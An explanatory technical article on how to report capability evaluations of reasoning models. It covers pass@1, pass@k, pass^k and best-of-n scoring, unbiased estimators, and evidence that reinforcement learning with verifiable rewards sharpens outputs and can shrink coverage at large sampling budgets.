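# How to Report Capability Evaluations of Reasoning Models When Reinforcement Learning Sharpens Their Outputs

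## What one-attempt and many-attempt scores measure

A capability evaluation gives an AI system a set of problems and counts how many it solves. For a large language model, the count depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows, because the model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on another. This matters most for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training them, raises the share of problems they solve on one attempt. But in many experiments, the original model catches up with or overtakes the trained one when both get dozens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. Researchers disagree about what that pattern shows, partly because some treat the scores as measuring things they don't measure.

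### From base model to reasoning model

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained for tasks. All later training is called post-training. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, follows a typical sequence. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trains on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and finally goes through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name the paper introduced.

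Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that compares the final number with an answer key, or runs the code against tests. The program gives a fixed reward only if the answer is correct.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a particularly simple version of reinforcement learning, which the company applied to a base model without fine-tuning it first. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and a rule-based program checked each one. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each output's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, and we ignore a separate reward for formatting, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each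 correct output gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes outputs with positive numbers more probable and those with negative numbers less probable. Over the whole run, the model's average one-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A training round's starting checkpoint is the exact model it began from. In DeepSeek's experiment, that was a base model. In *Tulu 3*, the RLVR stage began from a model that had already gone through fine-tuning and preference tuning, so comparing the RLVR-trained model with the base model would mix the effects of all the stages.

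### One model, many possible answers

Sampling 16 outputs is useful only because the outputs differ. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. A full attempt consists of hundreds or thousands of these draws. The model therefore has a probability distribution over answers to a given problem, and some fraction of that probability is assigned to correct answers.

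The fraction of attempts that succeed varies widely between problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three programming problems on which a single program from its model, Codex, passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If the same model writes ten independent programs per problem, the chance of at least one success is nearly 1 for the first problem, 0.84 for the second and 0.05 for the third. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.35 for the first and negligible for the other two.

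The standard scores differ in how they summarise that distribution and in who or what chooses the final answer. Each is an average over the problems in a benchmark.

| Score | Success on a problem means | What picks the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | a single attempt is correct | nothing; there is only one |
| pass@k | at least one of k attempts is correct | the verifier, with the answer key or tests in hand |
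| pass^k | all k attempts are correct | nothing; every attempt has to be right |
| majority vote (cons@k, maj@k) | the most frequent final answer among k is correct | a count of matching answers |
| best-of-n | the top-rated of n attempts is correct | a scorer, such as a reward model |

The verifier is what checks whether an attempt succeeded, such as an answer key, unit tests, or a proof checker. Coverage, many papers' term for pass@k, is the share of problems solved at least once within a stated number of attempts.

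Pass@1 measures success on a single attempt, even when it is estimated from many responses. *DeepSeek-R1* reports pass@1 on AIME using 64 responses per question to reduce noise in the average, which can be mistaken for giving the model 64 chances. A model that gets 16 of the 64 right scores 0.25 on that question, whereas its pass@64 would be 1.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure the reliability of agents that handle customer-service requests, since such agents need to succeed for every customer. Its gpt-4o agent completed about 61% of retail tasks on one trial, but only about 25% on all eight of eight trials. If every task had been equally hard, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of them (0.61 to the eighth power), so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Pass@1 can't reveal this difference,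 because it would be 61% in both cases.

### Who picks the answer

Majority voting samples many solutions to a problem and keeps the most common final answer, so it needs no answer key to choose one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used it with 40 solutions per problem from Google's PaLM-540B and raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method requires answers that a program can match against one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding more samples makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer.

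Best-of-n uses a scorer to choose one of n samples, so its gain over a single sample depends on the scorer. A further-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of Chen and colleagues' problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when the scorer picked the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model, and 77.5% when the scorer picked one that passed the tests. The 77.5% figure is pass@100, which is best-of-100 with an oracle scorer that uses the tests.

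The gap between the two can grow very wide. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the voting or reward-model method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41%, because these methods often failed to select a correct answer that was among the samples.

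*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) expresses the probability of success as the probability that at least one candidate is correct (coverage) times the probability that the selector then picks a correct one. More samples raise coverage towards 100%, but the probability of picking a correct candidate can stay low. For example, if a model solves a problem 5% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a system that submits a random accepted answer will be right only 32% of the time (0.045 out of 0.045 + 0.095), even with unlimited samples.

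Pass@k measures practical performance where a reliable checker is available at the time of use, as with formal proofs. Elsewhere it is an upper bound on what any method of selecting from the same k attempts could achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, chose pass@k over voting and best-of-n because they wanted to know which problems a model could solve, and a poor selector would have missed some of them.

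### Estimating the scores from a batch of attempts

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k attempts and see whether any of them is right. The result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n (200 in their case, for k up to 100), count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. With n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four attempts from the eight, and 15 of them use only the six failures. The estimate is 1 − 15/70 = 0.786.

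The formula from Chen and colleagues is unbiased, which means that its estimates average out to the true value over many batches. With only eight attempts, any single estimate can still be far off. They also show that a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, consistently underestimates. It uses the observed success rate, here 2/8, and gives 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.684 for the same batch. This calculation assumes that the same failed attempt can be drawn more than once.

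Yao and colleagues give the matching estimator for pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of sets of k attempts that contain only successes. The same eight attempts give 1/28, or 0.036, for k = 2 and zero for k = 4, because only two of them succeeded.

Applying the power formula to a benchmark's average causes a different error, in the opposite direction. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would yield 96% coverage. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured rate on each problem, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems and ten attempts help little on those. A reader therefore needs the counts for each problem to calculate pass@k, and cannot derive it from a published pass@1 alone.

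### Sharpening and expansion

Distribution sharpening means concentrating probability on outputs the model already favoured, without making new ones reachable. Expansion means that the trained model can solve problems the starting checkpoint did not solve within the same stated number of attempts.

A definition of expansion has to include the sampling budget. Brown and colleagues observe that any model that gives every possible sequence a non-zero probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples, so nothing would count as expansion. If training raises the success probability on the Codex problem from 0.005 to 0.5, an evaluator who allows ten attempts will see the starting checkpoint fail 95% of the time and will probably record a newly solvable problem. An evaluator who allows a thousand will see that checkpoint succeed 99% of the time and record the same training as sharpening.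 Even a score of zero doesn't prove that a problem is out of reach. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia, a family of small open models, solved none of a set of competitive-programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, which only puts an upper limit on the success probability.

"Sharpening" also has a narrower technical sense, so the word can mean different things in different papers. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) defines it as raising the probability of each output to some power above 1 and rescaling, with no information about which outputs are correct. If a model puts 0.7 on a wrong output and 0.3 on a right one, squaring and rescaling gives 0.84 and 0.16, so the model becomes more confident and less accurate. In the paper's experiments on hard competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on a correctness reward consistently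 beat this kind of sharpening on one-attempt accuracy. This is good evidence that the reward matters, but much weaker evidence of expansion, because a reward can raise one-attempt accuracy just by making correct answers the model could already reach more likely.

The looser sense of "sharpening" is the relevant one for measurement. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses it in asking whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities or amplifies rewarded behaviours that the base model already had. The paper adds that supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning also sharpen a model's distribution, so a finding of sharpening does not by itself show that RLVR caused it.

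### A score and a gain

For any one model on a fixed set of problems, with the same settings and verifier, pass@1 can never exceed pass@k, because further attempts can only add successes. A one-attempt score therefore understates what the model can solve with many attempts, often by a lot, although people sometimes worry that a high pass@1 exaggerates what a model can do.

A one-attempt comparison can overstate how much training added to the set of solvable problems. In an invented benchmark of 100 problems, the starting checkpoint solves 80 with probability 0.25 each and never solves the other 20. The trained model solves 60 with probability 0.9 each and never solves the other 40.

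| | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 20% | 80% |
| Trained model | 54% | 60% |
| Gain from training | +34 points | −20 points |

Both models score higher at 64 attempts than at one, as they must. The developer could truthfully announce that training raised the score from 20% to 54%, and a user who asks each question once would notice the difference. But it would be wrong to add that the model can now solve 34 problems that it could not solve before training. Yue and colleagues reported crossings of this kind in real models.

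Even the second column doesn't show which problems each model solved. A fall from 80 to 60 could mean that the trained model lost 20 problems and gained none, or that it lost 25 and gained 5 that the starting checkpoint never solved. The second case would be expansion on those five problems despite the lower total. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to publish results for each problem, or at least the overlap between the sets of problems the two models solved.

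An experiment could address the question about RLVR by giving the starting checkpoint and the trained model the same problems, verifier and number of attempts, k. It would record which problems only the trained model solves, which only the starting checkpoint solves, and how both lists change as k grows.

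## How training can raise one-attempt scores and reduce coverage

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of that expression over its problems, so two models with the same distribution of p have identical pass@k curves, even if they solve different problems. Pass@1 is the mean of p, and models with the same mean can have very different curves.

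### Why the curves cross

For example, a base model might have p = 0.2 on every problem, while a trained model has p = 0.9 on 70% of the problems and p = 0 on the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The curves cross between five and six attempts. But pass^6, the chance that all six attempts succeed, is near 0 for the base model and 0.37 for the trained one. The trained model is better for a customer-service agent that has to succeed every time, while the base model is better for someone who has a proof checker and can run 20 attempts.

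Further attempts help only where p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Oh and colleagues analyse training that moves p to 0 or 1 on a random fraction of tasks and leaves the rest unchanged. They prove that the area between the pass@k curve and its final height shrinks by exactly that fraction, whether p moves to 0 or to 1. They also measured a shift towards both 0 and 1 in released models.

At large k, the comparison depends mostly on the hardest problems. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, compares a problem with a per-attempt success probability of p = 0.01 to one that training has pushed down to p = 0.0001. The difference barely affects a one-attempt score, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 0.92 for the first and 0.025 for the second. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 on an easy problem, by contrast, adds a lot at k = 1 and practically nothing at k = 256. *How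 Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, for one common curve shape, the dependence on hard problems is exact, in that the negative logarithm of pass@k shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1).

The curves can also cross more than once. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that they cross at most as many times as the two models' cumulative distributions of p do, and constructs examples with up to six crossings. In the example above, they can cross only once. On a real benchmark, an evaluator who sees the base model overtake the trained model at k = 50 does not know which model leads at k = 10,000.

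### What ideal training would do

None of this explains why training would push p to zero on 30% of the problems. The objective gives it no reason to. Reinforcement learning often maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint. For one problem, write π₀(y) for the starting checkpoint's probability of producing output y, π(y) for the trained model's, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is

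Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

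r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

and, after rearranging,

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the total 1. There is no other maximum. As *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows, the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and this distribution, so any other choice of π scores lower. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution and that control theorists derived it in the 2000s.

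In RLVR the reward is usually 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The optimum then multiplies the probabilities of correct outputs by exp(1/β), leaves those of wrong outputs unchanged, and rescales. This multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β). With β = 0.5 the factor is about 7.4, which raises p = 0.2 to 0.65 and p = 0.01 to 0.07. The factor is always greater than 1, so every p strictly between 0 and 1 rises. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Invisible Leash?* that this kind of reweighting cannot lower expected pass@k at any k. It would raise the base model in the example to p = 0.65 on every problem and put its pass@k curve above the original at every k.

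Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that some recent RLVR methods drop the penalty. The conclusion still holds for these methods, because the reward alone is highest when the model always answers correctly, which means p = 1 wherever a correct output is possible. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, a weak penalty drives it towards a few valid outputs, which reduces variety. Losing variety on a problem is different from losing coverage, because a model that writes the same correct proof every time has a pass@k of 1 on that problem.

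So if coverage falls, the cause must be some difference between actual training and the ideal. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, reaches the same conclusion and looks for the cause in the small number of attempts used for each update.

### Hard problems often give no signal

The ideal optimum depends on every possible output, but a real update uses only a small group of them, often eight or sixteen. GRPO, the algorithm behind *DeepSeek-R1*, scores each output against the group's average reward. If all eight outputs are wrong, each reward equals the average, every score is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. When the chance of a correct output is p = 0.01, this happens in 92% of groups (0.99⁸). At p = 0.1, it still happens in 43%.

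Groups in which every output is correct also provide no training signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used the measured solve rates of 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a mathematics dataset, to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be either all correct or all incorrect. They also show that when c of a group's G outputs are correct, the size of the update is proportional to √(c(G − c))/G, which is largest for an even split. Averaged over groups of eight in their simplest one-parameter case, a problem with a solve rate of p = 0.5 gets an update about 18 times as large as one with p = 0.01.

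A silent group, in which every answer fails, does not reward wrong answers, as Zhou stresses, but it also does nothing to preserve the rare correct ones. Algorithms such as PPO, which train a second network to predict the reward, can still adjust after a group of failures, but Oh and colleagues note that they too can reinforce a success only if the group contains one.

Groups with mixed results can also miss unusual correct methods. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and a tenth of its correct outputs (5% of all outputs) use an unusual method. A formula in *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group produces an update without containing the unusual method: 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. The risk is highest at intermediate sizes because very small groups often produce no update and large ones usually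 include the method. Plyusov and colleagues show that the probability of the unsampled correct outputs can shrink while the total probability of a correct answer grows. This doesn't reduce coverage on that problem, but coverage falls if another problem can be solved only by the unusual method.

### Every problem uses the same parameters

Liu proves that p would never fall on any problem without that dependence between problems, that is, if each problem had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient. In a real network, an update computed from one problem changes the weights the model uses on all of them.

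Liu represents this with a fixed set of strategies and the same probabilities of choosing each one on every problem. Suppose strategy A always solves 70% of the problems, strategy B always solves the other 30%, and neither works on the other's problems. A base model that picks each strategy half the time has p = 0.5 on every problem. Strategy A earns more reward on average, so training shifts probability towards it, and each update increases the average reward. When the model picks A 90% of the time, pass@1 has risen from 0.50 to 0.66, while pass@10 has fallen from above 0.99 to 0.90.

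Liu's paper concludes that every pass@1 gain lowers pass@k, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The proof assumes that each strategy is the only one, or very nearly the only one, that works on some of the problems. Liu's own counterexample has three strategies, each the best on one problem, and moving probability to the most general of them raises average success without lowering success on any problem. A crossover also requires the losses to fall on the hardest problems. The theorem doesn't establish whether a particular language model satisfies either condition.

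Experiments suggest that training on some problems can make a model drift and lose solutions to others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that learning on some training problems can hurt performance on others, an effect it calls negative interference, and that RLVR tends to concentrate its learning on problems the model already solves often. Zhou tested the drift explanation by changing the training method. The base model first gets eight attempts at each training problem. Problems it solves at least once get the ordinary GRPO update, and the rest get only a penalty for drifting away from the base model. With Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, over three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and coverage at large k compared with otherwise matched GRPO. The penalty supplies no new correct solutions to the unsolved problems, so the result fits the idea that ordinary training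 loses solutions by drift.

### Probability can move to a favoured wrong answer

The effect of drift on a problem depends on which other outputs the model was likely to produce. A simple model of drift is the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole output to an exponent above 1 and then rescales the probabilities. This distribution is the result of sharpening in Mittal and colleagues' narrow sense.

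Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a problem, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising these to the power of 4 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. If the first answer is correct, the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt rises from 0.5 to 0.87. If the second is correct, that chance falls from 0.3 to 0.11, and pass@10 falls from 0.97 to 0.70.

This example treats each answer as a single output. A real model can reach the same answer through many texts, and the exponent applies to each text separately. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.5, split evenly among five texts, while each wrong answer comes from a single text. The same exponent then lowers the right answer's probability to 0.05, even though it was originally the model's most common answer.

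The power distribution also differs from sampling at a low temperature, as Karan and Du explain in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Low temperature sharpens the choice of each next token, while the power distribution sharpens the choice among complete outputs. For example, one opening token might have probability 0.6 and lead to six equally likely outputs, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to just one. Raising the token probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing gives the first opening a probability of 0.84. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole outputs gives the second opening a probability of 0.98. Sharpening doesn't always reduce coverage, since Karan and Du preserved it while raising one-attempt scores by sampling from the power distribution of base models.

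Unlike the power distribution, RLVR uses information about correctness, which pushes the other way. Yang combines the exponent, here α, with the reward weighting derived above and gets an exact expression for success after training:

log-odds after = α × (log-odds before) + 1/β + h

The term h compares how concentrated probability is among the correct outputs and among the wrong ones. It is strongly negative when probability is spread across many correct outputs but is mostly on one answer among the wrong ones. In the three-answer example with the right answer at 0.3, the reward would have to multiply the weight of correct outputs by about 3.4 just to return p to its starting value. Because h varies between problems, p can rise on one problem and fall on another that started with the same p.

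Yang found pairs of problems that a base model solved equally often but that training affected in opposite ways. A 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL, a model trained from it with RLVR, solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Across the model pairs Yang studied, hard problems improved on average, as the ideal optimum predicts. The loss of coverage at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could solve and the trained model no longer did. On those problems, more than 99% of the trained model's attempts ended normally with a final answer, typically the same wrong one each time. Even when given up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct working, the trained model still failed on most of them. These results are evidence against the common view that training makes easy problems easier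 and hard problems uniformly harder.

### Training on pass@k instead

An average of single-attempt rewards values an increase from 0.9 to 1 as much as one from 0 to 0.1, even though the latter does far more for coverage. One remedy is to make pass@k itself the training objective. Matrenok and colleagues derive the ideal result of doing so, keeping the KL penalty. The optimum has the same exponential form as before, but the fixed β gives way to a value that depends on the problem:

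β / [k(1 − p*)^(k−1)]

Here p* is the success probability after training. The divisor is the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k, or how much pass@k gains from a small increase in p. For k = 8 it is about 7.5 at p* = 0.01 and 0.06 at p* = 0.5, so the penalty hardly restrains the model on hard problems and holds it firmly on easier ones. Since p* depends on the penalty and the penalty on p*, the value has to come from solving an equation numerically:

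k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β × (log-odds of p* − log-odds of p₀)

where p₀ is the starting checkpoint's success probability. Solving it for a benchmark of just two problems, with β = 0.5, gives the last column below.

| | Starting checkpoint | Ideal training on pass@1 | Ideal training on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p on the easier problem | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| p on the harder problem | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
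| Average pass@1 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Average pass@8 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Both kinds of training improve on the starting checkpoint at one attempt and at eight, but one kind scores higher at one attempt and the other at eight. A crossover between two trained models therefore doesn't show that training made either of them worse. To show that, the evaluator has to compare each model with its own starting checkpoint.

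A larger weight on a hard problem still has no effect when its group contains no successful output. Shared parameters can also make the pass@1 and pass@k objectives conflict. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case with two problems, one at p = 0.86 and one at p = 0.10, whose updates pull the parameters in nearly opposite directions. In this case, a training step that raises pass@10 favours the hard problem so strongly that pass@1 falls. Training for pass@k has had some success in practice. Matrenok and colleagues cite Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in which training with a larger k increased the number of problems solved at least once. The version by Matrenok and colleagues needs only one output per problem at each step, and it matched a method that needs many.

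### When a correct answer counts as reachable

Reweighting by reward multiplies the probability of each output, and multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. Reweighting therefore can never give a model an output outside the starting checkpoint's support, which is the set of outputs with nonzero probability. This support argument seems to prove that RLVR cannot expand what a model can do.

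Wu and colleagues explain why it proves much less. A language model calculates token probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. Every finite text that the generation rules allow is therefore already in the support, including correct solutions to problems the model has never solved. Zero probabilities come from sampling settings, such as the top-p of 0.95 that Wu and colleagues used, which drops the least likely tokens once the others account for 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a dropped token cannot appear.

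They therefore replace support with a threshold, and call a problem accessible if its p exceeds some small ε. Ideal reweighting can add problems to the accessible set but never removes any. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000, raising a p of one in a million to about 0.02. Given 1,000 attempts each, the starting checkpoint would almost certainly fail on that problem and the trained model would almost certainly solve it. This meets the definition of expansion, although training has only reweighted outputs that the model could already produce in principle.

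Actual training would first have to produce a correct output. If p is one in a million and each group has eight outputs, that takes 125,000 groups on average, unless practice on other problems raises p in the meantime. So a nonzero p may still be too small to matter, and the theory doesn't specify how small is too small. This is also hard to determine by measurement. Wu and colleagues calculate that after zero successes in 8,192 attempts, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that p is below about 1 in 2,700. If p were one in a billion, the evaluator would nearly always see zero successes, and a training run would almost never find a correct output. But the evaluator would also see zero successes about 44% of the time if p were 1 in 10,000, and a long run might well find and reinforce a correct output at that rate.

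## Released models compared with their base models

The cheapest way to look for a crossover is to download published models from before and after a round of training and plot their pass@k curves. The researcher pays only for sampling and can cover many models, but cannot control how the developers trained them.

In DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 without raising pass@k. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) identify this as the first report of the pattern. The result came from one instruction-tuned model and two mathematics benchmarks, so it might not have held more generally. In 2025, Yue and colleagues tested it across several model families, subjects and training methods.

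### Mathematics, code and images

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They compared these with trained versions from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that applied GRPO directly to the base models with a reward for correct answers only. They also included two models known for strong competition results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. Open projects for code and image problems usually start from a model that has already had some tuning, so for those problems Yue and colleagues compared each trained model with the tuned model it started from.

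They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.95, and allowed most of them 16,384 tokens per attempt. They drew 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. If anything, leaving out examples favours the trained model, because base models often format their answers badly unless the prompt shows them what to do.

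The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts (k = 128). On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO led their base models by nearly 30 points with one attempt but still fell behind with more attempts. The results for code and images followed the same pattern.

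SimpleRL-Zoo's recipe is public, but it gives only the start and end of training. Yue and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a competition collection. During training, they tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
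| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the one-attempt gain came in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, the model gained about 3 points at one attempt on Omni-MATH and lost more than 4 points at 256 attempts. So a crossover may depend on when the developers stopped training. On MATH500, the model at step 150 was still a point ahead of the base model at k = 256, a small exception to the paper's summary that base models score higher at large k on every benchmark. The six training algorithms in the paper gave similar results.

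### Are the solved problems the same ones?

For two cases, Yue and colleagues also listed the problems that each model solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 coding problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting checkpoint solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and one other. In each case, the trained model missed four problems that the earlier model had solved.

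That one coding problem counts as expansion at this budget, but more sampling from the starting checkpoint could turn up a solution, as happened with AceReason-Nemotron. Its developers reported that it solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting checkpoint, which solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 94% chance of failing 64 attempts in a row.

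They write on their project page that if the base model can't solve a problem, the trained model can't either. The coding list shows that this isn't always true. But they say on the same page that they aren't claiming reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model, and that larger models and more training data might change the result. This second statement fits their evidence better.

They then asked whether the trained model's solutions, and not only its solved problems, were already present in the base model. For this they used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of T tokens, it is

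exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token t | the problem and all earlier tokens))

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and drew 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version. They then measured each response's perplexity under the base model. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and 2 means that its average uncertainty was that of a coin toss. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so the trained model wrote the kind of text that the base model is most likely to produce. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model.

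Two problems are too few for such a general conclusion. Perplexity is also too coarse a measure, because it averages over tokens. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to 999 tokens of a solution and one in a million to the remaining token, where the solution takes a decisive step. The perplexity is 1.13, compared with 1.11 if the base model had given that token 0.9 as well. The base model would almost never write this solution, but the solution's perplexity would look ordinary. The lists of solved problems are therefore better evidence for sharpening than the perplexity test, even though they cover only about 80 problems.

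### Is it only a loss of randomness?

The trained model may still be able to solve the lost problems but sample too narrowly to show it. Training usually lowers the entropy of a model's output, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Yue and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. On AMC 2023, a temperature of 0.9 raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy seems to explain only part of the loss.

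The match is only approximate because entropy per token includes uncertainty about wording, and a model can vary its wording a lot while always trying the same method. A higher temperature also adds randomness to the arithmetic, where it can only do harm. Oh and colleagues later found the same limits when they raised the temperature of four large released models to as much as 1.3. Coverage at larger budgets usually rose, but one-attempt accuracy never improved, and one of the four, Google's gemma-4-31B-it, hardly changed.

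Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on long solutions written by a stronger one. The pass@k curve of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, lay well above that of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k they tested. A base model therefore doesn't necessarily score higher at large k, and the test can detect expansion when it happens. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the distilled model learned from a large supply of outside solutions, while the RLVR models learned only from their own attempts.

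### Agents

These results do not show whether the pattern is specific to mathematics and code, which make up a large part of pre-training data. That data contains far fewer examples of agents calling tools and reacting to the results, so one might expect post-training to make tool-use tasks solvable in the first place.

Oh and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, with 3 to 35 billion parameters. They ran each model 128 times on every task in three benchmarks. In WebShop, the model searches a simulated shop and must buy a product that exactly matches a request. In the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the model calls functions over several turns, and a program checks the resulting state. ACEBench also tests tool use, but only 20 of the 770 tasks they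 used were multi-turn agent tasks.

The most striking case is gemma-4-31B on WebShop. The post-trained model was far more accurate with one attempt, but the base model overtook it at about the third. After 128 attempts, the base model had solved over 85% of the tasks and the post-trained model 56%. A third of all tasks were solved only by the base model, and 1.4% only by the post-trained model.

The results for individual tasks show where the lead came from.

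| WebShop tasks, gemma-4-31B | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in all 128 attempts | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved in some attempts | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training emptied the middle category, and more of its tasks ended up at "never" than at "always".

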